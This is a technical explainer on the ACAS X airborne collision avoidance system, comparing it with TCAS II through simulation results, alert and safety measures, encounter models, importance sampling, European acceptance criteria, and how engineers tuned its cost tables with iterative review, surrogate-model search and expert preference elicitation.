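Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their logic and TCAS II with both the noisy sensor and a perfect one. They used encounters from a statistical model fitted to US radar data, which makes this a fairer test than the head-on encounters described earlier.

| Logic | NMACs per million encounters: perfect sensor | NMACs per million: noisy sensor | Encounters with an alert: perfect sensor | Encounters with an alert: noisy sensor |
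|---|---|---|---|---|
| New logic, probabilities for time left | 61 | 70 | 11.6% | 20.1% |
| New logic, single estimate of time left | 37 | 34 | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| TCAS II | 154 | 143 | 46.6% | 50.3% |

With the probability table for the time left, noise increased alerts by nearly three quarters and NMACs by about 15%. The new logic still had half the NMACs of TCAS II and fewer than half the alerts. It paid for this with strengthened advisories, which it issued in 11% of encounters, compared with 1% for TCAS II. The version with a single estimate of the time left was safer still but alerted about twice as often, so the probability table that saved so many alerts also gave up some safety. (The slight falls in NMACs in the other two rows are probably chance.)

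Noise worsened performance more in head-on encounters, where the new logic's rate rose from 1 to 29 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per million and TCAS II's rose from 61 to 75. The probability table uses bearing to estimate where the intruder is heading, so a large bearing error can make a dangerous intruder look as if it will pass to the side.

None of these runs included a version of the new logic that ignored the noise, so they don't measure how much the averaging helps.

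The worst results came when both aircraft carried the new system and the systems didn't communicate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a joint table that assigns an advisory to each aircraft, and each system looked up the advisory for its own aircraft. This produced 8 NMACs per million encounters with perfect sensors, compared with 12 for TCAS II, but 165 with noisy sensors, compared with 14 for TCAS II. In one encounter, each system estimated that its own aircraft was above the other, and both issued advisories to descend. The aircraft passed 15 ft apart vertically and 356 ft apart horizontally.

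### Costs added in flight

ACAS X avoids such clashes as TCAS II does, over the same data link. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second aircraft gives every advisory that conflicts with the message a penalty large enough to rule it out, then chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this scheme with the noisy sensor and a table computed for intruders without a collision avoidance system. They counted 7 NMACs per million, half as many as with TCAS II.

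Engineers call a cost of this kind an online cost. They use online costs for requirements that would otherwise need new variables in the table, for example anything that depends on how long ago the last advisory ended. Asmar lists those in the 2013 version, in which an NMAC has a cost of 0.65:

| Situation | Online cost |
|---|---|
| Any advisory below about 1,000 ft | infinite |
| "Descend" at 2,500 ft/min below about 1,550 ft | infinite |
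| Any advisory in the first 3 seconds of tracking an intruder | infinite |
| Advisory that conflicts with the other aircraft's message | infinite |
| Reversing or ending an advisory within 10 seconds of issuing it | 0.05 |
| Any other change within 10 seconds | 0.025 |
| New advisory within 10 seconds of the end of the last one | 0.05 |

The altitude limits differ by 200 ft depending on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, which keeps advisories from switching on and off repeatedly near the boundary. The finite costs are large compared with those in the table. An early reversal has to reduce the probability of an NMAC by nearly eight percentage points to offset its online cost.

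An infinite cost is effectively a hand-written rule. It can also contradict the table, whose costs may be based on the assumption that the aircraft can descend later, when the low-altitude rule will forbid it. To test how much this matters for coordination, Asmar built most of the coordination rules into the table, which required five times as many states. When both aircraft carried ACAS X, the risk ratio was 0.053 without coordination, 0.00185 with a refined set of online costs and 0.00183 with the larger table. The refined online costs therefore reduced risk almost as much as the larger table did, but the comparison doesn't cover the low-altitude rules.

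### Two intruders at once

A table that included a second intruder would be hundreds of times larger, so ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. TCAS II also treats intruders one at a time, but it picks an advisory for each and then reconciles the advisories by rule, after discarding the information about how bad the alternatives were. Following only the advisory for the nearest intruder can be worse, since it may send an aircraft down, away from one intruder and toward another just below.

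One simulated encounter with two intruders produced these costs:

| | Descend | Climb | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1 | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Intruder 2, moving away | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.00695 | 0.00841 | 0.00601 |
| Higher of the two | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |

For each advisory, ACAS X takes the highest cost across all intruders, then picks the advisory for which that cost is lowest. Adding the costs instead would count the alert penalty twice for a single alert, which would be enough to prevent an alert in this encounter. ACAS X advised a descent, and the aircraft passed safely between the two intruders. TCAS II advised a climb too late, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) followed.

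Across 500,000 encounters with two intruders and a noisy sensor, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred in 0.20% of encounters when the system used the higher of the two intruders' costs, 0.23% when it added the costs, and 0.30% with TCAS II. Removing the small credit for each second without an advisory lowered the rate for the higher-cost method to 0.14% but slightly increased the number of alerts. All of these rates are far higher than with one intruder.

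Each cost is still based on the assumption that the system will face only that one intruder from the next second on. If the second intruder in the example had been a more urgent threat, the aircraft would have had to climb again right after descending. For encounters with several intruders, Asmar's version adds a special "level off" advisory that has no costs of its own in the table.

### When to say "traffic, traffic"

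The table contains costs only for resolution advisories (RAs). A traffic advisory (TA) has no direct effect on where the aircraft goes, so minimising collisions and RAs gives no reason to issue one. In 2012 the FAA expected ACAS X to use new criteria for TAs, tied more closely than those of TCAS II to helping the pilot spot the other aircraft and react faster to an RA. *Traffic alert optimization for airborne collision avoidance systems* (Puntin and Kochenderfer, 2013) addressed this problem.

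The system could issue a TA when the expected cost of giving no RA, which is already in the table, rises above a set limit. In the five-level example with two steps left, that cost is 0.025 at level 2, 0.125 at level 1 and 0.20 at level 0. A limit of 0.1 would trigger a TA at levels 0 and 1. The pilot at level 0 would then be looking for the other aircraft while the system waits before choosing which way to send them. A rule based on how close the system is to issuing an RA would work less well at level 0, because waiting still has a clearly lower expected cost there.

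## How is an unnecessary alert defined and counted?

Most performance measures for ACAS X concern resolution advisories (RAs). An RA is unnecessary if the encounter would have stayed safe without it, so engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system and compare the results.

### Right at the time, needless afterwards

Even a perfectly designed system gives unnecessary alerts. In the five-level example, the system alerts at level 1 with two steps left, where an aircraft that never received an alert would collide a quarter of the time. Three quarters of these alerts are therefore unnecessary in hindsight, although each was the best decision given the information available. The unnecessary alerts can't be distinguished from the others when they are issued, so a designer can't remove only those.

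The simulated history without the alert is partly guesswork. If a pilot obeyed TCAS II, the radar recorded the avoidance manoeuvre and not the flight that would otherwise have followed. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, with TCAS II in European traffic. To build its encounter model, EUROCONTROL removed the effect of RAs from the tracks wherever an aircraft had reported one. This corrects the flight path, but it doesn't establish whether the pilot or a controller would have intervened anyway.

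The developers of ACAS X mostly count alerts during the normal procedures that set off most TCAS II alerts, such as 500 ft visual separation, rather than judging alerts one at a time. Some of the alerts counted this way are justified. When Holland and colleagues examined encounters in which ACAS X still gave a corrective alert, they found imprecise altitude keeping, sensor noise and real mistakes in levelling off. EUROCONTROL also uses a geometric test, which counts resolution advisories between aircraft that pass more than 1.2 nautical miles apart horizontally in terminal airspace, or more than 2 nautical miles apart en route.

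### Three families of measures

Holland and colleagues divide the measures into safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability. EUROCONTROL combines the last two but defines several measures more precisely.

| Family | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk ratio | NMAC probability with the system divided by the probability without it |
| Safety | Induced NMAC | An NMAC that occurs only with the system |
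| Safety | Unresolved NMAC | An NMAC that occurs both with and without the system |
| Operational suitability | Overall alert rate | How often aircraft receive RAs, especially in normal procedures |
| Operational suitability | Disruptive alert rate | How often RAs order a climb or descent |
| Operational suitability | High vertical deviation | An RA takes the aircraft more than 300 ft (or 600 ft) outside the altitudes of its original path |
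| Pilot acceptability | Reversal | An RA changes from climb to descend or the other way round |
| Pilot acceptability | Altitude crossing | An RA sends the aircraft through the intruder's altitude |
| Pilot acceptability | Very complex sequence | Three or more RAs, not counting a final weakening |
| Pilot acceptability | Split sequence | More than one "clear of conflict" for the same intruder |

Induced NMACs usually get more attention than unresolved ones, but the distinction is less clear than it looks. Suppose two aircraft's altimeters indicate that they will pass 60 ft apart, and an RA increases the indicated gap to 330 ft. With the altimeter errors in one of EUROCONTROL's examples, the probability of an NMAC falls from about 52% to about 5%. An NMAC is now possible only if the altimeters' combined error is between 230 and 430 ft, in which case the aircraft would have been at least 170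 ft apart without the RA. Strictly speaking, the RA induced all of the remaining 5%, although following it was clearly right. EUROCONTROL counts such risk as unresolved unless the RA made the aircraft cross altitudes, so its induced figures are lower than under a strict count.

The disruptive alert rate also depends on how "level off" advisories are classified. Holland and colleagues measure disruption by the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one, but they count "level off" as requiring no change because the pilot often intends to level off at that point anyway. This is reasonable near an assigned altitude but not for an aircraft cleared to keep climbing. Replacing climb and descend advisories with "level off" therefore lowers the disruptive alert rate even if the total number of alerts stays the same.

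Holland and colleagues judged a reversal by whether the first RA had been a poor choice. Their simulated pilot always followed the standard response, so they accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first RA and created a dangerous situation. EUROCONTROL calls a reversal unnecessary if the aircraft would have achieved the required vertical separation without it.

The totals also depend on the unit counted. If one pilot hears "climb" and then "level off" while the other hears "descend", there are three advisories, two alerted aircraft and one encounter. EUROCONTROL reports some results per aircraft and others per encounter, and in both cases a sequence of RAs on one aircraft counts once.

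A system could improve most of these counts by issuing no alerts, so the European criteria also cover missing alerts. They define a very close encounter as one within 0.5 nautical miles and 400 ft in terminal airspace, or within 1 nautical mile and 600 ft en route, and a corrective RA should occur in nearly all such encounters. Two aircraft 500 ft apart vertically can therefore be very close en route, although in the US the same spacing is the most common source of nuisance alerts.

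### Costs and measures

Engineers judge the system's performance by measures that are separate from the costs in its logic table, even where the names match. For example, the cost of a reversal determines how much extra collision risk the system accepts to avoid one, while the reversal rate is the number of reversals that occur in a set of test encounters.

Some measures have no corresponding penalty. The table has no variable for the procedure the aircraft are following, so engineers can't penalize alerts during visual separation specifically. They have to change more general penalties and check whether the number of those alerts falls.

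Keeping costs and measures separate also provides a check on the model, because measures taken from independent encounters can reveal errors that would not show up in the expected costs.

### Four sources of test encounters

Kochenderfer and colleagues' 2012 article describes recorded encounters, encounter models, stress tests and models of single procedures. The recordings cover more than 100,000 encounters, which Holland and colleagues say came from 21 busy US terminal areas. Engineers replay the tracks with ACAS X and TCAS II to see how each would affect present-day traffic. The recordings contain too few near mid-air collisions (NMACs) for engineers to measure safety from them.

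Encounter models fill that gap by generating new encounters with the same statistical properties as real ones. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the US models, which draw on 134 radar sites and 427,367 encounters. A model from the 1980s used 12 sites and 1,683 encounters. The 2008 paper reports about a year of radar data, though Holland and colleagues report nine months for the model used to test ACAS X.

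To build such a model, engineers search the radar tracks for aircraft that came close to each other and extract variables such as speed, vertical rate, turn rate, altitude band and type of airspace. They then fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In one of the networks, an aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its present vertical rate, its altitude band and the type of airspace. The network needs only thousands of probabilities, whereas listing every possible change of state would have required hundreds of millions.

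Katz and colleagues explain that one network usually generates the starting situation and another moves it forward step by step. If a controller is in contact with at least one aircraft, the controller's instructions may link the two flight paths, so the model generates them together. When the pilots rely only on sight, a separate model generates each path independently. Aircraft in the new models can manoeuvre several times during an encounter, while those in earlier models could manoeuvre only once in each dimension.

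Some models simulate a single procedure, such as parallel approaches, with or without a mistake by a pilot or controller. Recording enough of these mistakes in real traffic could take decades. Engineers can also use these models to test planned procedures. For stress tests, they take pairs of tracks from before TCAS and make them more extreme than anything in the radar data. These tests can reveal a weakness, but not how often it would matter in service.

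### One in a billion

Katz and colleagues use an NMAC probability of one in a billion to illustrate how hard rare events are to measure. A billion simulated encounters would produce one NMAC on average, with a 37% chance of none. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of NMACs seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 NMACs, or 100 billion simulated encounters.

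Importance sampling reduces the work. Engineers deliberately generate more of the dangerous encounters, then give each one a weight that corrects for the bias:

weight = probability of the encounter in the airspace model ÷ its probability in the biased sample

Suppose that one encounter in a million is of a dangerous type, that one in a thousand of those ends in an NMAC, and that no other encounters do. The true probability of an NMAC is then one in a billion per encounter. In a biased sample of 200,000 encounters, half of them of the dangerous type, about 100 end in an NMAC. Each of those 100 has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002. The estimated probability is 100 × 0.000002 ÷ 200,000, which is also one in a billion. An unbiased sample would need about 100 billion encounters to give an equally precise estimate.

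This works only if the engineers know which encounters are dangerous. A single NMAC among the supposedly harmless half would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to one in 100,000. If such NMACs are possible but none occurs in the sample, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the sample will show the error. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the biased sample is difficult, and describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sample over several rounds.

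EUROCONTROL concentrated its safety simulations in a similar way. In every encounter, the aircraft passed within 500 ft of each other horizontally, a distance that vertical RAs barely affect. Of the 9 million encounters, 6.6 million involved two equipped aircraft between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, and EUROCONTROL then scaled those results back to match such encounters' share of the traffic. It estimates that the risk ratio is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points, but warns that a single unforeseen type of encounter could change the estimate.

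### Encounters selected by TCAS II

The 100,000 US recordings have a different weakness, because they include only encounters in which TCAS II had alerted. An invented set of 1,000 encounters shows the effect:

| | ACAS X alerts | ACAS X does not alert |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II alerts | 50 | 50 |
| TCAS II does not alert | 30 | 870 |

ACAS X alerts in 80 of these encounters and TCAS II in 100, a reduction of 20%. Recordings selected in the US way would contain only the encounters in the first row, where alerts fall from 100 to 50, so the reduction would appear to be 50%. Replaying such recordings works well for counting the alerts that ACAS X removes, but it misses most of those it adds.

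ACAS X could issue alerts where TCAS II would not. In the 2012 results of Kochenderfer and colleagues, it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS II on parallel approaches. Holland and colleagues replayed more than 27,000 encounters from the New York area and found no new places with frequent ACAS X alerts. The selection of encounters weakens this finding, because the recordings included none from places where TCAS II had never alerted. Encounter models and models of single procedures don't depend on past TCAS II alerts, so they can reveal new alerts, but only in situations that somebody has modelled.

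EUROCONTROL selected its recordings differently. It started with more than 12 million flight hours of radar data covering nine countries and found about 1.6 million encounters that might have set off a safety alert. After further filtering, it simulated encounters with both systems and kept the 1,628 in which either one issued an RA. This set includes encounters like the 30 in the second row above. For example, ACAS X issued six alerts to aircraft that were climbing or descending slowly before levelling off, while TCAS II issued one. The US selection could have missed most of these alerts.

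The European set is much smaller, so some differences could be due to chance. Where there were too few recordings for 95% confidence, EUROCONTROL added encounters from a model of ordinary traffic, 200,000 in all.

### What Europe required

SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme, set acceptability criteria for ACAS X in 2015. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes two tiers of measures, each measure with a rationale and a proposed threshold. The first tier contains the requirements that ACAS X had to meet:

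| Measure | Requirement relative to TCAS II |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio, overall and between two equipped aircraft | At least 5% lower |
| Risk ratio when one pilot ignores the RA, including in encounters like Überlingen | At least 5% lower |
| Induced and unresolved risk | No increase in either |
| Very close encounters with a corrective RA | At least 95%, similar to TCAS II |
| All RAs | At least 5% fewer |
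| RAs when one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from a level one | At least 5% fewer |
| Climb or descend RAs for the level aircraft in that situation | At most 5% more |

The second tier has twenty measures. Most of them, including reversals, crossings and very complex sequences, must not get worse. A shortfall is acceptable if results improve enough elsewhere, so a lower risk ratio could make up for a few more reversals. The US developers' stated rule was stricter and required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS II on every measure.

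SESAR wrote its criteria to guide development, and EUROCONTROL treated them as guidance when it assessed the finished system. Nearly all of the criteria compare ACAS X with TCAS II, and none sets an acceptable number of unnecessary alerts. A system that gave 5% fewer RAs than TCAS II could meet the criterion for total RAs even if most of its RAs occurred in normal operations.

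## How was the logic tuned against those measures?

Engineers chose the costs for the first ACAS X logic tables to prevent collisions and reduce alerts. In simulation the tables did both, but they also gave advisories that pilots were unlikely to accept. Holland and colleagues describe how engineers spent fifteen months adjusting the costs until ACAS X also compared well with TCAS II on operational suitability and pilot acceptability. The engineers needed nine iterations to produce the version for an FAA flight test in August 2013.

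### From a fault to a new cost

In each iteration, a computer calculated a logic table from the current costs. Engineers then ran ACAS X and TCAS II through the same encounters, with the same sensor noise and pilot response. They compared the two systems on every measure and listed where ACAS X fell short. A team of experts described the behaviour they wanted instead and ranked the items by importance. The engineers who set the costs then worked out which ones governed each behaviour and changed them. If no existing cost governed a behaviour, they added one.

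The engineers also examined hundreds of individual encounters, because statistics alone would have missed some faults. They looked especially at encounters in which the two systems behaved very differently. When they found bad behaviour in one encounter, they described it in general terms so that a computer could count how often it occurred in the rest. They also used a cockpit simulator to check whether alerts came at a useful time and lasted long enough.

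### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

The first iteration produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one encounter, ACAS X reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

The system chooses an advisory every second, and when the two aircraft are at similar altitudes, a small change can make the opposite direction look better. With a reversal penalty of 0.01, as in the 2011 list, a reversal is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by more than one percentage point. The model assumes that the pilot responds to every new advisory after three seconds, however many came before, but a real pilot would probably stop trusting the system.

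The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for every reversal after the first, which effectively forbids more than one. TCAS II has a similar rule.

In the first iteration, altitude crossings were 54% more common than with TCAS II. The system later reversed many of these advisories when crossing no longer looked best, which also raised the reversal count. Pilots dislike climbing toward an aircraft above them, and a crossing may contradict the controller's clearance. The engineers adjusted the costs to favour crossings only when the aircraft were closing fast vertically. By the ninth iteration, crossings were 53% less common than with TCAS II. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS II advised a crossing, ACAS X gave no alert, and many of those aircraft would have passed at a safe horizontal distance.

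Disruptive alerts took longer to fix. In the first three iterations, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS II but gave more orders to climb or descend. An invented example shows how this can happen. An aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min, every alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) carries a penalty of 1. "Level off" would leave a 0.4% chance of an NMAC, for a total expected penalty of 0.014. "Climb" would leave a 0.3% chance, for a total of 0.013, so the system orders a climb to reduce the chance of an NMAC by 0.1 percentage points.

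The engineers raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. Suppose the new penalty is 0.001 for every 500 ft/min, and an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min. Levelling off adds 0.002, for a total of 0.016, and climbing at 1,500 ft/min adds 0.005, for a total of 0.018. The system advises levelling off because its total is lower. Without the new penalty, the totals would be 0.014 and 0.013, and the system would advise climbing. Over the next six iterations, the real system replaced many climb and descend alerts with "level off" and "monitor vertical speed".

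These faults came from gaps in the costs and the model the engineers had written down, not from computing errors. Each table was the best one for those inputs, and the engineers discovered what was missing by looking at the results.

### What the ninth iteration achieved

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% | −59% |
| Risk ratio, induced NMACs only | 1.62% | 0.81% | −50% |
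| Risk ratio, unresolved NMACs only | 1.90% | 0.67% | −66% |
| All alerts | | | −59% or −50% |
| Disruptive alerts | | | −28% |
| Reversals | | | −65% or −68% |
| Altitude crossings | | | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | | | +6% |

Where two figures appear, the first comes from the summary table in the paper by Holland and colleagues and the second from its main text. The table and text also differ on level-offs 1,000 ft from other traffic. Alerts there fell by 71% according to the table and 55% according to the text, while disruptive alerts fell by 55% and 76% respectively. The direction of the change is the same in every case, but the main result, the reduction in alerts, is uncertain by nine percentage points.

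Most of the eliminated alerts were mild. If TCAS II gave 100 alerts, 40 of them disruptive, a 59% reduction in alerts and a 28% reduction in disruptive ones would leave ACAS X with 41 alerts, about 29 of them disruptive. Pilots would hear fewer alerts, but a larger share would require a climb or descent.

Strengthened advisories became more common because ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advisory that it predicts will be safe, and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS II often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later. It weakened such an advisory to "level off" more than 9,200 times in the recordings, while ACAS X did so 14 times. In one recorded encounter, TCAS II issued advisories for a descending aircraft to descend through the intruder's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X waited slightly longer and issued a single "level off", which the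 pilot was about to do anyway. The extra strengthenings are a reasonable tradeoff for less disruptive initial advisories, although they broke the engineers' rule that ACAS X must equal or beat TCAS II on every measure.

A bigger concern is that the engineers counted alerts on the same recordings they had used to find the faults. After nine iterations, some of the improvement may be specific to those recordings. Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, an FAA presentation, gives totals for a set that also included parallel approaches, formation flights and all military traffic:

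| Logic | Encounters with an alert | Compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | 140,265 | |
| Run 9, used in the 2013 flight test | 98,546 | −30% |
| Run 11 | 118,576 | −15% |
| Run 12, same surveillance as TCAS II | 94,035 | −33% |
| Run 12, with satellite position broadcasts | 86,115 | −39% |

On this wider set, the flight-test logic reduced alerts by only 30%. Run 11, apparently the first tuned to cope with altimeter errors, lost half of that reduction. Run 12 regained it and was also safer than run 11 when both aircraft carried the system. So the reduction in alerts depends on the mix of traffic and on what else the system has to handle.

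### How many alerts is one NMAC worth?

Raising the cost of an alert reduces alerts but usually allows more collisions. The five-level example shows how the two are linked. For an aircraft that starts at level 0 with two steps left, changing only the penalty for each step under an advisory gives these results:

| Penalty per step | Average number of steps under an advisory | Probability of collision |
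|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.06 to 0.25 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Above 0.30 | 0 | 37.5% |

Reducing the time under an advisory from two steps to one adds six percentage points of collision risk, and the system makes that change once the penalty exceeds 0.06. Going from one step to half a step adds 12.5 points, or 25 points per step saved, and the system makes that change at a penalty of 0.25. The penalty therefore sets the largest increase in collision risk that the system will accept to avoid one more step under an advisory.

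In the real table, likewise, an alert cost of 0.01 means that the system accepts up to about 100 alerts to prevent one NMAC.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted safety against alert frequency for head-on encounters. They varied the alert cost from zero to one, kept the other costs fixed and ran 100,000 simulations for each point. For TCAS II they varied the starting altitude instead, because its alert thresholds widen with altitude. At the same level of safety, the new logic alerted far less often. Designers can use such a curve to choose the alert cost that meets a required level of safety. They can also, the two suggest, start from an acceptable number of alerts and choose the cost that gives the most safety. Someone still has to set the required level of safety or the acceptable number of alerts, because the curve doesn't determine either.

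In another test, they computed a cautious version of the logic that allows for several possible levels of randomness in how aircraft move. With an alert cost of 0.01, it alerted in 96.3% of a set of dangerous encounters and allowed 295 NMACs per million. With an alert cost of 0.1, it alerted in 83.1% and allowed 2,900 per million. The higher cost thus avoided about 50 alerts for each additional NMAC, which is within the range of 10 to 100 that the two costs imply. TCAS II alerted in 92.9% of these encounters and allowed 11,300 NMACs per million, so the logic with the higher alert cost produced both fewer alerts and fewer NMACs than TCAS II.

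### Parallel runways

Kochenderfer and colleagues published interim results in 2012, after six runs of the tuning process. ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS II overall, 56% fewer at 500 ft separation and 78% fewer at 1,000 ft. On parallel approaches, however, it gave over a third more alerts (10,363 compared with 7,580). Their article puts the safety gain at both 47% and 54%. The risk ratios in its chart, 0.0896 for TCAS II and 0.0480 for ACAS X, give a reduction of 46%, so the 54% is probably the share of risk that remained.

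The engineers hadn't included parallel approaches in the model behind the table because they are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. The logic therefore treated two aircraft descending side by side like any other two aircraft that close together.

This mattered because some airports depend on closely spaced parallel approaches. These approaches accounted for 13% of the RAs recorded in busy US areas between October 2010 and March 2011, and for 92.6% of those around San Francisco (Smith, 2013, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, MIT thesis). Pilots often respond by switching TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, which stops the nuisance alerts but also removes the protection that RAs provide.

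It is hard to tell a normal approach from a dangerous one. An aircraft turning toward its own runway may briefly point at its neighbour, and one weaving slightly as it lines up may seem to be leaving its path. Waiting for more information helps, but the time to alert can be short. Smith calculated that, with runways 3,000 ft apart and a pilot who takes five seconds to react, an aircraft veering off at about 30° could leave the system only 5 to 10 seconds to alert.

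The solution was a separate mode, ACAS Xo, which applies a special logic to a designated aircraft on the neighbouring approach. The standard logic, ACAS Xa, covers all other traffic. The standard table has no variable for the procedure under way, so the designation supplies that information.

### Searching with a surrogate model

Smith tuned this mode with an automated search. The logic had 46 adjustable parameters. Smith shortlisted eight, tested how strongly each affected the results, and kept five. To score a combination of settings, a computer simulated 100,000 parallel approaches, built from real flight paths with large deviations heavily overrepresented, and calculated

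score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

Lower scores are better. The nuisance alert rate is the share of encounters that produce an alert, counting only those in which no NMAC occurs whether or not the system is used.

Simulating every combination would take far too long, so Smith used a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slow simulation. Smith first simulated 40 combinations spread across the range, then fitted a smooth surface to their scores, assuming that similar settings give similar scores. The surface gives a predicted score for any untried combination and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

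The search next simulates the combination with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.0080. One candidate will almost certainly score 0.0079, for an expected improvement of 0.0001. Another is equally likely to score 0.0065 or 0.0105. Its average is worse than the current best, but it has a 50% chance of improving the score by 0.0015, so its expected improvement is 0.00075. The search therefore tries the second candidate. After each simulation, the computer refits the surface and chooses again.

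Smith ran 80 further simulations this way, and the 63rd gave the best score. Its risk ratio was 0.0014, compared with 0.0049 for TCAS II, and its nuisance alert rate was 12.9%, compared with 35.8%. Smith then returned each parameter in turn to its standard ACAS Xa value to see how much it had contributed:

| Parameter | Change from ACAS Xa | Nuisance alert rate with the ACAS Xa value |
|---|---|---|
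| Cost of an alert | +50% | 20.5% |
| Time for which alerts may continue once the aircraft are close horizontally | +67% | 10.7% |
| Horizontal distance that counts as a conflict | −72% | 51.6% |
| Vertical distance that counts as a conflict | −10% | 24.1% |
| Range at which a special calculation for slowly converging aircraft begins | −33% | 70.9% |

Restoring the old time limit reduced nuisance alerts but raised the risk ratio to 0.0070, worse than TCAS II's. The penalty for an alert, the most obvious parameter to adjust, made less difference than the horizontal conflict distance or the range for slow convergence. The tuned logic counts a pass as a conflict only if it is within 278 ft horizontally, although Smith still measured safety by the usual 500 ft.

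This is a legitimate way to get better behaviour, but it changes what the table means, because the expected costs no longer reflect the risk of an NMAC as everyone else defines it. Tuning also changes what the table means in the standard version, because Castle lists the randomness of the modelled aircraft's motion among the parameters that the tuning process adjusts. Engineers could have estimated that randomness from radar data alone. Once they also tune it to get good results, the model no longer purely describes traffic, and only tests on encounters not used in tuning can show whether the good results hold more generally.

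In Smith's tests on newly generated approaches with many mistakes, the tuned ACAS Xo logic had a nuisance alert rate of 2.2%, compared with 13.3% for TCAS II. In approaches with only ordinary deviations, the rates were 4.2% and 18.1%. ACAS Xo was at least as safe as TCAS II in both sets. These results suggest that the improvement wasn't specific to the tuning data. However, all of the runways in these tests were 3,000 ft apart, and some real ones are as close as 700 ft.

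### Asking experts to choose

By 2014, the FAA was using a similar search for ACAS X as a whole. According to Castle, computing a table took 5 minutes, simulating its performance took 20 minutes, and choosing the next settings took 5 seconds. Analysts reviewed the best candidates once a week and changed the objective if they disliked them. At about 20 minutes per cycle, the search could try about 500 tables between reviews if it ran nonstop.

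A fast search makes the choice of objective more important, because the search can improve its score by doing worse on anything the objective leaves out. In Smith's search, the lowest nuisance alert rates, around 6 or 7%, mostly came from settings with a vertical conflict distance of zero, and those settings failed to prevent about half of the NMACs. The search would have chosen one of them if it had minimized only nuisance alerts. Minimizing only NMACs would have produced a system that alerts too often to be useful.

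An objective therefore has to weigh many measures, but experts find it difficult to state the weights directly. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, another MIT thesis, Lepird (2015) instead asked aviation experts from around the world to compare pairs of designs. According to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), this lets experts shape a system without putting a value on each parameter.

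In a simplified example with invented numbers, design A allows 2 NMACs and gives 1,000 alerts, while design B allows 3 NMACs and gives 800 alerts. An expert who prefers A to B would accept 200 extra alerts to avoid one NMAC. Design C also allows 3 NMACs but gives only 500 alerts. If the same expert prefers C to A, they would not accept 500 extra alerts to avoid one NMAC. These two answers put the exchange rate between 200 and 500 alerts per NMAC, and the next pair of designs can be chosen to narrow it further.

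Experts make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a method that treats every answer as final could rule out the right weights. A Bayesian method treats each answer as evidence that makes some weights more likely and others less. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) describes one such method. In simulations with artificial experts, including fallible ones, it approached the expert's true preferences faster than existing methods. The researchers also used it with real experts to tune ACAS X, and the resulting design matched their preferences better. These results are good evidence that the method captures experts' preferences, but they can't show whether those preferences are right.

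Lepird tuned traffic advisories (TAs) differently, using a genetic algorithm to find designs in which no measure could improve without another getting worse. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best designs found so far. The results suggested changing the TA logic itself, and TA performance improved on every measure after that change. Adjusting costs can only find the best trade-off that a given logic allows, so poor trade-offs may be a reason to change the logic.

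### Who sets the exchange rate?

Because ACAS X must equal or beat TCAS II on every measure, its engineers could largely avoid deciding how many extra alerts are justified to prevent one NMAC. But many designs could satisfy that rule. The engineers could have kept the risk ratio of TCAS II and used the whole improvement to reduce alerts, or kept its alert rate and made the system safer. Holland and colleagues gave safety priority and left the ranking of other goals to the experts who reviewed each iteration.

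Smith alone chose the weighting, after trying six that ranged from 97.5% on the risk ratio down to 80%. Smith picked 95% because it gave the best tuning and agreed with a ranking of the designs by hand. The trade-off these weights set between NMACs and nuisance alerts depends on the test set. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the 100,000 simulated approaches would have ended in an NMAC, so preventing one NMAC improved the score as much as avoiding about 1,300 nuisance alerts. If only one approach in 10,000 would have ended in an NMAC, preventing one would have counted as much as avoiding about 190,000 nuisance alerts. Anyone asked to approve such weights should see them converted into nuisance alerts per NMAC for realistic traffic.

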